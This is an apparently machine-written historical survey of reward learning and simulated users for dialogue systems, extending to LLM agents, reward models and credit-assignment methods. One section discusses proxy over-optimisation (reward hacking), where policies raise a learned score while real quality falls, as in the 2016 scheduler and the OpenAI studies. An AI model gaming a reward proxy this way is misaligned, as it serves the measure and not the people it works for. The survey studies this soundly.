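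In 2011 Senthilkumar Chandramohan, Pietquin and two colleagues proposed another way to build a simulated user from recorded calls. Dialogue researchers normally treated the system as the decision-maker and the caller as part of its surroundings. Chandramohan and his colleagues swapped these roles, giving the caller a policy and a reward and treating the recordings as examples of the caller's behaviour. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the caller's reward from the recordings, then ordinary reinforcement learning to work out how a caller with that reward would behave, including in situations absent from the recordings. For example, if callers tolerate two confirmations and hang up at the third, a suitable reward might add points for a finished booking and subtract more with each repetition. Paek had suggested inverse reinforcement learning in 2006 as a way to find the system's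 reward, whereas the 2011 method produced the system's practice partner. A weakness of all inverse reinforcement learning is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

### Training on one simulator and testing on another

Researchers usually tested a learned policy on the same simulator they had used to train it, and the policy usually beat the hand-written ones. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues objected in 2005 that this amounts to testing on the training data. They fitted three simulators (the bigram model, Levin's and Pietquin's) to the same 697 recorded dialogues, in which 97 people had used four travel-booking systems. They used each simulator to train a policy for the one-way flight task over 100,000 simulated calls, then tested every policy on every simulator.

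A system earned 25 points for each of the four items it obtained and 25 more for each one it confirmed, and lost 1 point per action, so a perfect call would score a little under 200. The best of the four hand-written systems had averaged 108.2 in its recorded calls. The policy trained on the bigram simulator scored 129.9 on that simulator, apparently an improvement of 20%. On Pietquin's simulator, the same policy scored 62.9, well below good hand-written systems. Policies trained on Levin's or Pietquin's simulator, however, also did well on the bigram one.

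In many states, the bigram policy had learned to only mention a value in passing, as in "to New York", and wait for a reply. In the recordings, such a mention could accompany a question, which callers answered. The bigram simulator pairs each system act with the replies that followed it, so it also produced replies when there was no question. Pietquin's simulator seldom replied to a bare mention, so the policy could spend several turns repeating itself, losing 1 point each time.

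All three learned policies also opened by asking for all four items at once. Averaged over states, they requested more than 90% of the items still unknown, while the hand-written systems requested between 24% and 43%. Real callers would probably have struggled with this, and the recogniser would have made more mistakes on their long answers. Swapping simulators could not expose the fault because none of them represented either problem. Schatzmann and his colleagues assumed that the high scores came partly from unrealistically cooperative simulated callers.

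Schatzmann and his colleagues had no live callers on whom to test the policies. As a partial check, they used 643 of the recorded dialogues to see whether conversations went better when the system behaved more like a learned policy. The correlations were weak, at 0.28 for the policy trained on Pietquin's simulator, 0.21 for Levin's and 0.16 for the bigram policy, and the last was not statistically significant. The experiment shows convincingly that a policy's apparent quality depends on the simulator, but it gives little evidence of how good any of the three would have been on the telephone. They concluded that there were "serious doubts" about training and testing on the same simulator, and repeated the warning in their survey a year later.

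Leaving one user behaviour out of a simulator can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose policy A confirms three times and succeeds in 98% of calls with a simulator that never hangs up, while policy B confirms once and succeeds in 92%. A is better on the simulator. But if real callers hang up with probability 10% at each confirmation, A succeeds in 0.98 × 0.9³, or about 71% of calls, and B succeeds in 0.92 × 0.9, or about 83%. The two policies are equally good when the probability of hanging up is about 3%, so the designer needs to know this probability quite accurately to choose between them. Testing on a second simulator that never hangs up would not reveal the error.

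### Hidden operators and live callers

One response to the warning was to build simulators from better data. Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, used a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the machine. While 21 people drove in a simulator, six "wizards" helped them find songs on an in-car music player. Software deleted words from some of the drivers' requests before the wizards saw them, to imitate recognition errors. This method needs no working system, and the wizards could respond as they liked, so the recordings covered more than one policy.

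The recordings contained only 177 wizard turns that presented search results, so a plain bigram model would have given a quarter of the possible pairs of system act and user response a probability of zero. Rieser and Lemon built two simulators that filled these gaps differently. The first pooled similar system acts and gave them the same response frequencies, while the second added one to every count. Both stayed close to the recorded frequencies, with KL divergences of 0.095 and 0.087, against 0.43 for random responses. They trained the policy on the first simulator, whose behavior was more varied, and tested it on the second, which was slightly more realistic.

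Then 17 people used the learned policy and a second policy that imitated the average wizard, in 204 dialogues altogether.

| Average per dialogue | Learned policy, simulated | Learned policy, people | Wizard policy, simulated | Wizard policy, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5.9 | 5.1 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Items in on-screen lists | 11.2 | 8.7 | 61.4 | 52.2 |
| Reward | 44 | 38 | −1,741 | −628 |

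For the learned policy, Rieser and Lemon found no significant difference between simulated and real users, and concluded that it transferred well. People also preferred it, rating the ease of the task 5.5 on average against 4.8 for the wizard policy. But the simulator was inaccurate for the wizard policy, because real users tended to start with the most specific detail they had, such as a song title, while simulated users mostly waited for the system to ask. The simulation correctly predicted that the learned policy would shorten dialogues, but because of this mismatch it put the saving at 2.5 turns per dialogue, compared with 0.8 for real users. The test was also easier than use in a real car, because people typed their requests and the system had no recognition errors to deal with.

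The other approach was to make learning fast enough to do without a simulator. Milica Gašić and colleagues at Cambridge estimated the value of each action with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses experience in one state to improve estimates for similar states. It also measures the uncertainty of each estimate, so the system can focus on trying actions it has little information about. Jurčíček and colleagues reported that this cut the number of dialogues needed from tens of thousands to several hundred, which made learning from real users conceivable. Later in 2011, Gašić and her colleagues trained a policy directly on people, who supplied the rewards. A few hundred dialogues were enough for a usable policy, although the learning method had to allow for unreliable ratings.

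Orange's appointment service on the 1013 number also learned from live calls, of which it handled more than 8,000 a month. Developers wrote several alternatives wherever they were unsure what the system should do, and the system updated its choices after every call. Jurčíček and colleagues report that it performed significantly better than a carefully hand-tuned version. Learning from live calls removes the difference between training and real use, but it exposes real callers to the policy's early mistakes. Orange limited the harm by letting the system choose only among options that a developer had approved.

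### Language models as customers

The 2019 version of preference-based fine-tuning did not need a simulated user. Developers needed one again when they began to build agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many turns and use software tools. Training or testing an agent takes many conversations, and developers usually get them by instructing another language model to play the customer.

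In 2026 two groups compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent handles customer-service requests and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

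The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They gave more details at once, were more uniformly polite and complained less when something went wrong. With GPT-4o as the customer, 1% of turns were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% for people. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Newer models may not close this gap, since Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. In a small test, telling a model how people behave lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

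In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied the simulated customer. Across four simulators, the agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so changing the simulator alone can make an agent look better or worse. They then gave 18 tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, chosen so that the agent's success rates with a simulated customer were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%. The two averages were close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, but in only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%.

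Some of this mismatch is probably noise, because the simulated rates came from only five attempts per task. An agent that fails a task five times out of five might still succeed at it sometimes, so even repeating those tasks with the same simulator would have given a higher rate. This noise does not explain the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were a worse guide for the second group. In both studies people were acting out assigned tasks, so customers with problems of their own might differ from the simulators even more.

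Training with an unrealistic simulated user can also hurt an agent's performance. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents trained with ideal simulated users lost about 11 percentage points when the simulated user left out information. Agents trained with the less forthcoming user also worked with the ideal one, at least for the smaller of two models. This resembles the 2005 result, in which policies trained with the better simulators also worked on the bigram model, but not the reverse.

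Researchers are also building better simulators. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained to write the user's side of a conversation match people better than assistants told to play a user. The result did not carry over to τ-bench, where Zhou and colleagues tested four specially trained simulators. These scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the group's index, partly because they were bad at following role instructions. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator trained on human conversations and judges it by how well agents trained with it perform. In eight environments, these agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they did so with all nine simulated users that neither group had trained on. This test repeats the 2005 cross-test on a larger scale and, like the original, cannot detect a fault that all the simulators share.

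The recent studies show little sign of drawing on the earlier warning. Zhou and colleagues cite the 2006 survey, which contains the warning, but only as an example of older simulators used to optimise dialogue policies. They do not cite the 2005 experiment, and they credit robotics with the idea of a gap between simulation and reality. Seshadri and colleagues cite nothing by Schatzmann and no user simulator from before 2017. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated users, mentions the early agenda-based simulators as history. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) presents overfitting to a simulated environment as a general problem in reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues may have known about the 2005 result through the survey. They give similar advice to Schatzmann and his colleagues, which is that agreement among several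 simulators is useful but claims about real users need to be tested with real users.

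## Turning one rating of a conversation into a reward for each turn

Callers usually rate a call once, after it ends. Suppose a telephone service asks a caller to repeat the destination twice, then finds the right train, and the caller rates the call 4 out of 10. The service should learn from this rating that finding the train was good and asking again was bad. One call is not enough to learn this, because a caller who didn't mind repeating the destination but found the train too expensive could also give a 4.

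Working out how much each turn contributed to a conversation's rating is a credit assignment problem. NJFun's algorithm solved part of it by giving a high value to prompts after which calls tended to go well. But a reward at the end of a call reflects the combined effects of every turn, so the algorithm needs many calls to separate them, and callers' ratings were scarce. Dialogue researchers therefore tried to learn more from each rating and to predict ratings for calls that nobody had rated.

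### A formula for satisfaction

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed to predict satisfaction from measurements of the conversation. Their formula assumes that satisfaction rises with success at the task and falls with various costs:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

The success measure κ (kappa) is the share of items, such as the departure city, that the caller and the system communicated correctly, corrected for chance. If they got 79.5% right and chance alone would give 7.9%, κ is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or about 0.78. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs (utterances that correct a misunderstanding). N converts a measurement to the number of standard deviations above or below the average, so that seconds, utterances and κ are comparable. Linear regression then finds the weights α and wᵢ that best fit users'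 answers to a satisfaction questionnaire.

Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data for 16 users of two train timetable services. Service A checks what it heard with yes-or-no questions. Service B works what it heard into its next question and relies on the caller to object. The regression kept two predictors:

Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

Service A's users did better at the task, with κ 0.24 standard deviations above average, but the number of repairs in their conversations was also 0.69 standard deviations above average. A's performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44, compared with 0.44 for B, so a designer who looked only at task success would have chosen the service with the lower performance.

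Once researchers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction from the logs and stop handing out questionnaires. A reward model in preference-based fine-tuning also predicts human judgments so that people don't have to rate every output. Walker's reward for ELVIS was a formula of this kind, and Rieser and Lemon used one for their music player.

PARADISE also included a way to divide a call's costs among the items discussed. Annotators mark which items each utterance is about, and an utterance about two items counts half towards the costs of each. When a caller objects, "No, I want to leave from Torino in the evening", this counts as half a repair for the departure city and half for the time of day. The formula can then score the part of the call about the departure city on its own. In the invented example, A's way of repairing a wrong city scores −0.28 and B's scores 0.45. Scoring parts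 of a call assumes that weights estimated from whole calls also apply to their parts, which Walker and colleagues said needed testing. For ELVIS, Walker used the predicted satisfaction as a single reward for the whole call.

According to *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2012), Lars Bo Larsen objected in 2003 that neither theory nor experiments supported PARADISE's linear formula. In a linear formula, each repair lowers the predicted satisfaction by the same amount, no matter how many came before it or whether the call succeeds. In *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability* (2003), Larsen also found that researchers mostly put their satisfaction measures together ad hoc and rarely validated them. In his data from about 700 calls to a home-banking service, 97% of users said they had completed their tasks, but only 74% had. Larsen suspected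 that satisfaction follows perceived success more closely than actual success, which would bias the formula's predictions. He did find that PARADISE could predict users' attitudes in a subset of problematic calls.

The weights can also change from one version of a system to the next. Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, fitted the formula to two experiments on a weather information service, with 76 and 68 users. A hidden person interpreted the users' speech in both experiments and also chose the replies in the first. The two fitted formulas had no predictor in common. In the first experiment, the best predictor of satisfaction was how often the service had no data to offer, and the formula explained 58% of the variation. In the second, the predictors were the share of checking questions, κ and elapsed time, and the formula explained 26%.

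Part of this difference may be real, since a program had replaced the person who chose the replies. But the difference is still a problem if the formula is used as a reward, because the formula has to remain accurate as training changes the policy. Walker and colleagues had advised caution about applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks.

### Scores at every exchange

A PARADISE formula is usually fitted to finished calls. Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, wanted a score at any point in a call, so that a system could change its approach or bring in a human operator before the caller gave up. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, explain that getting such scores by asking callers after every exchange is impractical on a working telephone line, because callers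 would have to press a button or speak a number each time, which makes the call longer and changes how it goes.

Schmitt and his colleagues therefore had three advanced students listen to 200 recorded calls to Let's Go, a bus information line in Pittsburgh. The students rated each of the 4,885 exchanges from 5 (very good) to 1 (very poor). Every call started at 5, and guidelines discouraged large jumps between neighbouring exchanges. The researchers called the result "interaction quality" instead of satisfaction because the raters were not the callers. The raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.72, but all three gave different scores in 21% of exchanges. The researchers used the median of the three scores for each exchange.

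They then trained a classifier to predict the score from the system's logs. Averaged over the five possible scores, it was right 61.6% of the time, against 20% for guessing. With only the speech recogniser's measurements it reached 60.5%, so it was mostly detecting whether the system had understood the caller. Adding hand-made labels of the caller's anger hardly helped.

The students' scores resembled callers' scores but were not interchangeable with them. In a laboratory study with 38 users, who did rate every exchange, Ultes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between users' and experts' scores. Classifiers trained on the experts' scores predicted the users' scores with 34% to 35% accuracy, while the best classifier trained on the users' scores reached 50%. Ultes and colleagues still recommended expert ratings, mainly because they are much cheaper.

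An interaction quality score describes the call up to that point, so the credit for an exchange would be the change in the score. If the score fell from 4 to 3, the exchange would get −1. But *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Miehle and Minker, 2017) used only the last score in its reward. A call lost 1 point per turn and earned 20 points if its final predicted quality was at least 4. The learning algorithm still had to work out which turns had led to the 20 points.

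They compared this with the same reward based on task success, using simulated callers to Let's Go. After 1,000 training calls, the policy trained on quality succeeded in 56.3% of calls and the policy trained on success in 45.4%, a difference that was not significant over five training runs. Average predicted quality was 2.0 for the policy trained on quality and 1.5 for the other. Since no score is below 1, an average of 2.0 means that at most a third of the calls reached the threshold of 4, so neither policy was good. The quality figures also come from the estimator that supplied the reward, so they are weak evidence of satisfaction. The success rate is better evidence because it is independent of the estimator, and it was no lower for the policy trained on quality.

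*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) describes a later estimator, a neural network that predicted the scores better. Ultes trained it on one domain and used its estimates as the reward in others with similar tasks, again with simulated callers. Estimated satisfaction rose and task success stayed about the same.

Rating every exchange by hand takes a lot of work, so other researchers had tried to derive the score for each exchange from one rating of the whole conversation. Schmitt and colleagues describe two such attempts from 2010, and both did little better than chance. But a reward only has to lead to good decisions, so it doesn't need to reproduce how a caller felt at each moment.

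### Regressing ratings on what happened in the call

*Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that starts from conversations someone has rated as a whole. It looks for a reward for each turn, so that the rewards in a conversation add up to roughly that conversation's rating. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needs examples of expert behaviour, but this method can use conversations from any policy, even a bad one. A company can therefore use its old logs once someone has rated them.

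The derivation takes four steps.

1. Describe each state *s* by a list of features φ(s), such as "the system is asking for a repeat", and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = θ·φ(s). The weights θ are unknown.
2. Add up the rewards over a dialogue *h*. Because the weights are the same in every turn, the total is θ·μ(h), where μ(h) = Σ γᵗφ(sₜ) is the sum of the dialogue's features. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later turns count for less.
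3. Treat the rating *v* as this total plus random error.
4. Choose the weights that minimise Σ (vᵢ − θ·μ(hᵢ))², the sum of the squared differences between ratings and totals.

Step 4 is ordinary linear regression, with the solution θ = (Σ μμᵀ)⁻¹ Σ μv when the matrix has an inverse.

A simple example has two features, requests to repeat and correct answers, and no discounting. One call has two repeat requests and a correct answer, and is rated 4. Another has only a correct answer, and is rated 8. If *a* is the reward for a repeat request and *b* the reward for a correct answer, then 2a + b = 4 and b = 8, so a = −2. These rewards predict a rating of 6 for a third call with one repeat request and a correct answer, but the caller rates it 7. No values of *a* and *b* fit all three ratings exactly. Regression on the three calls leaves *a* at −2 and raises *b* to 8.33, which gives predicted ratings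 of 4.33, 8.33 and 6.33, in the order the calls were introduced.

The method cannot separate events that always occur together. If every rated call with a correct answer also ends with a goodbye, giving the answer 8 and the goodbye 0 fits the ratings as well as giving each 4. El Asri and her colleagues had this problem in their 2012 paper, which introduced an earlier version of the method. In the appointment service they studied, one step always led back to the same earlier step, so the regression had no unique solution. They chose among the solutions with a standard technique that favours small weights. More ratings of the same system would not have helped, although ratings of a system that behaved differently might have.

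Christiano and colleagues' 2017 reward model is based on the same assumption as this regression, that a person's judgement of a whole sequence reflects the sum of the rewards for its steps. El Asri and colleagues fit that sum to a dialogue's score, while Christiano and colleagues fit the difference between two sums to a person's choice between two sequences.

El Asri and colleagues also proved bounds on the error. If the ratings are noisy sums of this form, the bound on the squared error of the reward is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of rated dialogues. The bound on the resulting policy contains another factor, which is large if the policy spends much of its time in states that were rare in the rated dialogues, because a reward can fit the ratings well and still be wrong about the states it leads the policy into. El Asri and colleagues note that this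 factor is very hard to estimate.

In tests on randomly generated decision problems with 100 states, the error shrank as the number of rated sequences grew from 100 to 1,000. To match the method's performance with 500 rated sequences, one standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm needed demonstrations that were optimal in about 80% of states, and another needed 55%.

The 2012 paper shows that a learned reward can miss failures in a real service. Users had rated 740 calls to a line for booking a technician's visit, on a scale from −1 to 1. On 200 calls held out for testing, the learned reward was off by 0.29 on average. But it greatly overrated some calls in which the user accepted an appointment other than the one in the assigned task and rated the call poorly. The system could not distinguish these calls from successes because both ended in the same state, with an appointment booked.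 A policy trained on this reward would have received as much for booking the wrong appointment as for booking the right one.

### A better compromise or a worse service

The 2016 paper applied score-based inverse reinforcement learning to another appointment scheduler. Its corpus contained 1,734 dialogues in which users negotiated an appointment with a real system and rated the dialogue from 1 to 10. El Asri and colleagues used these ratings to train a score predictor with four inputs: the number of turns, the number of utterances the speech recogniser rejected, the recogniser's average confidence, and task completion.

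The rest of the experiment took place in simulation. A program played the user and accepted only its five favourites from 30 slots. A policy that acted at random held up to 1,500 dialogues with this program, and the predictor scored them. The researchers inferred a reward from these scores and trained a new policy on it. They compared this policy with a hand-written one that always repeated back what it had heard and accepted any slot that suited its preferences well enough. They repeated the procedure 100 times.

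| Policy | Predicted score | Turns | Rejected utterances | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Learned from 500 dialogues | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Learned from 1,000 dialogues | 8.42 | 4.9 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Learned from 1,500 dialogues | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Task completion here is the user's preference for the agreed slot plus half the system's preference for it, not the percentage of successful calls. The learned policy saved nearly two turns, but its lower completion score means that the appointments suited the two sides less well. El Asri and colleagues call this a better compromise between length and completion, and point out that dialogue length is known to strongly influence satisfaction.

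That may be right. Task completion was one of the predictor's inputs, so its predictions accounted for the loss. The saved turns and fewer rejected utterances outweighed that loss under the weights the predictor had learned from people's ratings.

However, over-optimisation of a proxy would produce the same numbers. A proxy is a measure used in place of the real goal, here a predicted score instead of a user's opinion. Over-optimisation means raising the proxy so far that the real goal suffers. The score rose by 0.18 on a ten-point scale, while the one measure of whether the user got a suitable appointment fell by 10%. No person rated a dialogue with the learned policy, and the same predictor supplied the scores for both training and evaluation. The narrow margins of error in the paper cover chance variation in the simulation, not mistakes by the predictor.

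A weight learned from the corpus may also be wrong for the simulation. Each task in the corpus had exactly one slot that was free for both sides, whereas completion in the simulation depended on how much each side liked the slot. Paek's complaint about comparisons with untuned policies applies too, because nobody had adjusted the hand-written policy to the predicted score. If that policy had skipped some of its confirmations, it might have saved turns without accepting worse appointments.

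In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI measured over-optimisation directly. They trained several summarising models against the same reward model, some much harder than others, and asked people to judge the summaries. Moderate training improved the summaries. With further training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries less and less, until the scores were inversely related to people's preferences.

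Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, also at OpenAI, studied this more systematically in 2022. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, reached a peak and fell. In one of their methods, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed the formula

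true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to its starting value when *d* is 10. The curve for reinforcement learning was similar but included a logarithm. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks.

The scheduling experiment cannot be placed on such a curve, since El Asri and colleagues varied the number of scored dialogues and had no measure of the true score. Nearly all the loss in completion had already appeared with 500 dialogues, and completion fell very little more as the predicted score rose further. That looks more like a fixed trade-off than a policy gradually learning to exploit flaws in its reward. The policy also had only about 80 states and four actions, which gave it far fewer ways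 to exploit such flaws than a language model has. The experiment is best read as a possible but unproven early case of over-optimisation. Having a few dozen people rate calls with both policies could probably have settled the question.

### Predicting success and asking when unsure

The Cambridge group worked on a simpler judgement, whether a call had succeeded. NJFun's designers could compute this because they had assigned the tasks, but nobody assigns tasks to ordinary callers. Even paid callers often depart from their instructions. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a caller who has to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address, but forgets to ask for the address. The automatic check records a failure, although the system answered every question and the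 caller is satisfied.

The group had previously handled such cases by training only on dialogues in which the check's result matched the caller's rating. This wasted data and was impossible with callers who had their own goals. In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) replaced the check with a neural network. The network takes as input 617 numbers describing each exchange, including what the caller probably meant and what the system did, and predicts at the end of the call whether it succeeded.

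They trained the network on calls with the agenda-based simulator, where the caller's goal is known. Simulated callers mention every part of their goal, so success means that the system supplied everything the caller asked for. A system should do the same for a real caller whose goal is unknown. With 18,000 training calls, the network judged more than 93% of new simulated calls correctly.

Su and his colleagues then used paid callers to train policies for a Cambridge restaurant service. Each policy received 20 points for predicted success, minus 1 point per turn. After 500 training dialogues, these policies did at least as well as policies trained with the old check. Callers considered 89.5% of the test calls successful, against 84.9% with the old check, but this difference could be due to chance. The new method more clearly reduced the number of dialogues needed, since the old check required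 about 850 to obtain 500 usable ones.

The network produces one rating per call and does not divide credit among the turns. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, trained three other networks to distribute the overall rating across individual turns. The policy received these turn rewards in addition to the main reward and learned faster with both simulated and real callers. El Asri and her colleagues had tried a related form of reward shaping in 2012, in which the reward for each turn is the change in the estimated value of the conversation. They relied on a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that adding rewards of this form leaves the best policy unchanged.

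The 2016 system no longer needed a simulator to learn what success is. It learned the policy and the reward model together, from callers' own verdicts, and asked for a verdict only when it was unsure. After each call, a network compresses the conversation into 64 numbers. Su and colleagues had trained this network on 8,565 earlier dialogues, simply to reproduce its input, so it needed no ratings. A Gaussian process then compares the 64 numbers with those of earlier calls and returns an estimate μ, which is positive if success is likely, and a variance σ² that expresses its uncertainty. The probability of success is

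p = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the system asks whenever *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.8. An estimate of 1 with no uncertainty gives a probability of 0.84, so the system records a success and doesn't bother the caller. The same estimate with a variance of 3 gives 0.69, so it asks. The answer trains both the reward model and the policy. The model also allows for callers who answer wrongly.

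Su and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of ratings they needed and made learning less sensitive to unreliable ones. However, the system doesn't request a rating when the model is confident but wrong. If the model confidently classifies a certain kind of failed call as a success, it keeps rewarding the policy for such calls until something else changes its estimate.

A year later, Christiano and colleagues also combined joint training with questions about uncertain cases, but they asked for comparisons instead of verdicts. Su and colleagues took the idea of asking about uncertain cases from active learning, a branch of machine learning, and cite a 2014 robotics paper that had applied it to rewards. Because active learning was already well known, the similarity is poor evidence that one group learned from the other.

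### Tokens and turns in language models

A language model chooses several hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to write a 200-word answer, but the reward model scores only the finished answer. In the classic form of preference-based fine-tuning, a second network called the critic predicts the final score from the text so far. Each token's credit depends on how the prediction changes when that token is added.

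Suppose the critic expects a score of 1.5 after reading the question, 1.6 after the first sentence of the answer and 0.9 after a wrong date, and the final score is 1.0. The first sentence gets a reward of 0.1, the wrong date −0.7 and the rest 0.1. These add up to −0.5, the difference between the final score and the first prediction. In practice, the algorithm averages over several later predictions, because any single one is unreliable. El Asri and her colleagues' 2012 shaping reward is also a change in estimated value, but both methods draw on much older textbook work on estimating value, so the similarity doesn't show that one came from the other.

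Many developers have since dropped the critic. Group relative policy optimisation, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, generates several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same credit. If two of four answers are correct and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each token in the correct answers +1 and each token in the wrong ones −1. Training therefore also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct answer. The method relies on large numbers of answers to average such errors out, which is practical when a program checks the answers.

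People can also judge the steps directly, as Schmitt's students did with exchanges. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. A reward model trained on these judgements was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers.

Conversations are harder to reward because the user's next message depends on the model's last one. If raters judge each reply alone, a clarifying question looks worse than an immediate answer, even when it would have saved three rounds of correction. *CollabLLM* (2025), by Shirley Wu and colleagues, instead has a simulated user continue the conversation several times from a given reply, and uses the average quality of these continuations as the reply's reward. In a study with 201 people, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and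 reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Because the reward depends on the simulated user, the simulator's faults can now affect the reward too.

*SWEET-RL* (2025), by Yifei Zhou and colleagues, uses a critic that scores each turn using information hidden from the agent, such as a reference solution. Its success rates on programming and design tasks were 6 percentage points higher than those of other multi-turn methods. The Cambridge network of 2015 had a comparable advantage in training because its labels came from simulated callers whose goals were known. Another 2025 method, group-in-group policy optimisation, finds points where several attempts at a task reached the same state and compares what the agent did next. NJFun's designers similarly pooled calls by state, but two free-form conversations seldom pass through the same state.

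Automatic tests of conversational agents still mostly return a single result per conversation. If an agent on τ-bench books the wrong flight after ten turns, the final database check detects the failure but does not show which turn the agent misunderstood the customer in.

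## Learning a reward from which of two dialogues is better

Score-based inverse reinforcement learning treats ratings as measurements on a common scale, so a rise from 3 to 4 counts as much as a rise from 7 to 8, and a 6 from one judge is equivalent to a 6 from another. Another method makes fewer assumptions and uses only the order of the ratings. If a judge gives one dialogue a 6 and another a 3, the learning program uses only the fact that the first was rated higher. Dialogue researchers tried this on single utterances in 2001 and on whole conversations in 2012.

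### Choosing among twenty wordings

AMELIA, an experimental travel-planning system at AT&T, often had to say several things in one turn. When a caller asked to fly from Newark to Dallas on September 1, it had to confirm both cities, the month and the day, and ask for a departure time. A sentence planner decides how to fit such items into sentences. Researchers usually wrote the planner's rules by hand, and these tended to interfere with one another.

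*SPoT* (Walker, Rambow and Rogati, 2001) replaced the rules with a generator and a ranker. The generator produces up to 20 candidates by combining the items more or less at random, using eight operations such as merging two clauses or turning one into a relative clause. The ranker scores the candidates and the system speaks the highest-scoring one, so the generator can be crude and produce some bad candidates.

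To train the ranker, the researchers generated 1,868 candidates for 100 turns from 25 dialogues. Two expert judges read each candidate in context and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the two ratings and converted them into ordered pairs, always pairing candidates for the same turn. Twenty candidates give up to 190 pairs, or fewer if some have equal ratings. A 1998 algorithm called RankBoost then gave each candidate x a score F(x), which is a weighted sum of yes-or-no features, and looked for weights that make this loss small:

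loss = Σ exp(−[F(x) − F(y)])

The sum covers all pairs in which the judges preferred x to y. RankBoost chose from 3,291 features, all describing sentence structure. It learned, for example, to add 0.94 to a candidate's score if the candidate began with a confirmation and to subtract 0.85 if it contained two or more pronouns. For the Newark caller, the judges gave 5 to a single question that mentioned both cities and the date, and 2 to a candidate that began "Leaving in September. Leaving on the 1st." The trained ranker scored these 0.85 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

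On turns not used in training, the ranker's choices had an average rating of 4.56, compared with 4.82 for the judges' own favourites and 2.76 for random choices. This test used the same two judges as the training, so for *Evaluating a Trainable Sentence Planner for a Spoken Dialogue System*, Rambow, Rogati and Walker asked 60 colleagues to rate the output for 20 turns. SPoT and AMELIA's hand-written templates both averaged 3.9, two rule-based planners averaged 3.5 and 3.4, and random combination averaged 2.7. AT&T had refined the templates over about 18 months, while collecting SPoT's training data took three person-days. Rambow, Rogati and Walker accepted that templates can reach any standard with enough work, so their claim was about how much work is required.

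Developers of language models use the same arrangement when they sample several answers to a question, score each with a reward model and return the best. The strongest version of OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), which answered questions with the help of web pages, chose among 64 answers this way. Neither system needs to change its generator to benefit from people's judgements. Choosing among samples from an unchanged generator also limits the damage from a bad ranker, because picking the best of 20 candidates can make any particular output at most 20 times as likely as before. Training a policy on the reward has no such built-in limit. SPoT's hand-written operations were a second safeguard, because they produced only valid sentences with the right content.

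The close resemblance is poor evidence that later researchers took the technique from Walker and colleagues, who had adapted it from Michael Collins. Collins used it in 2000 to choose among possible grammatical analyses of a sentence. Generating candidates and reranking them was common in language processing, so later researchers could have learned it from many sources.

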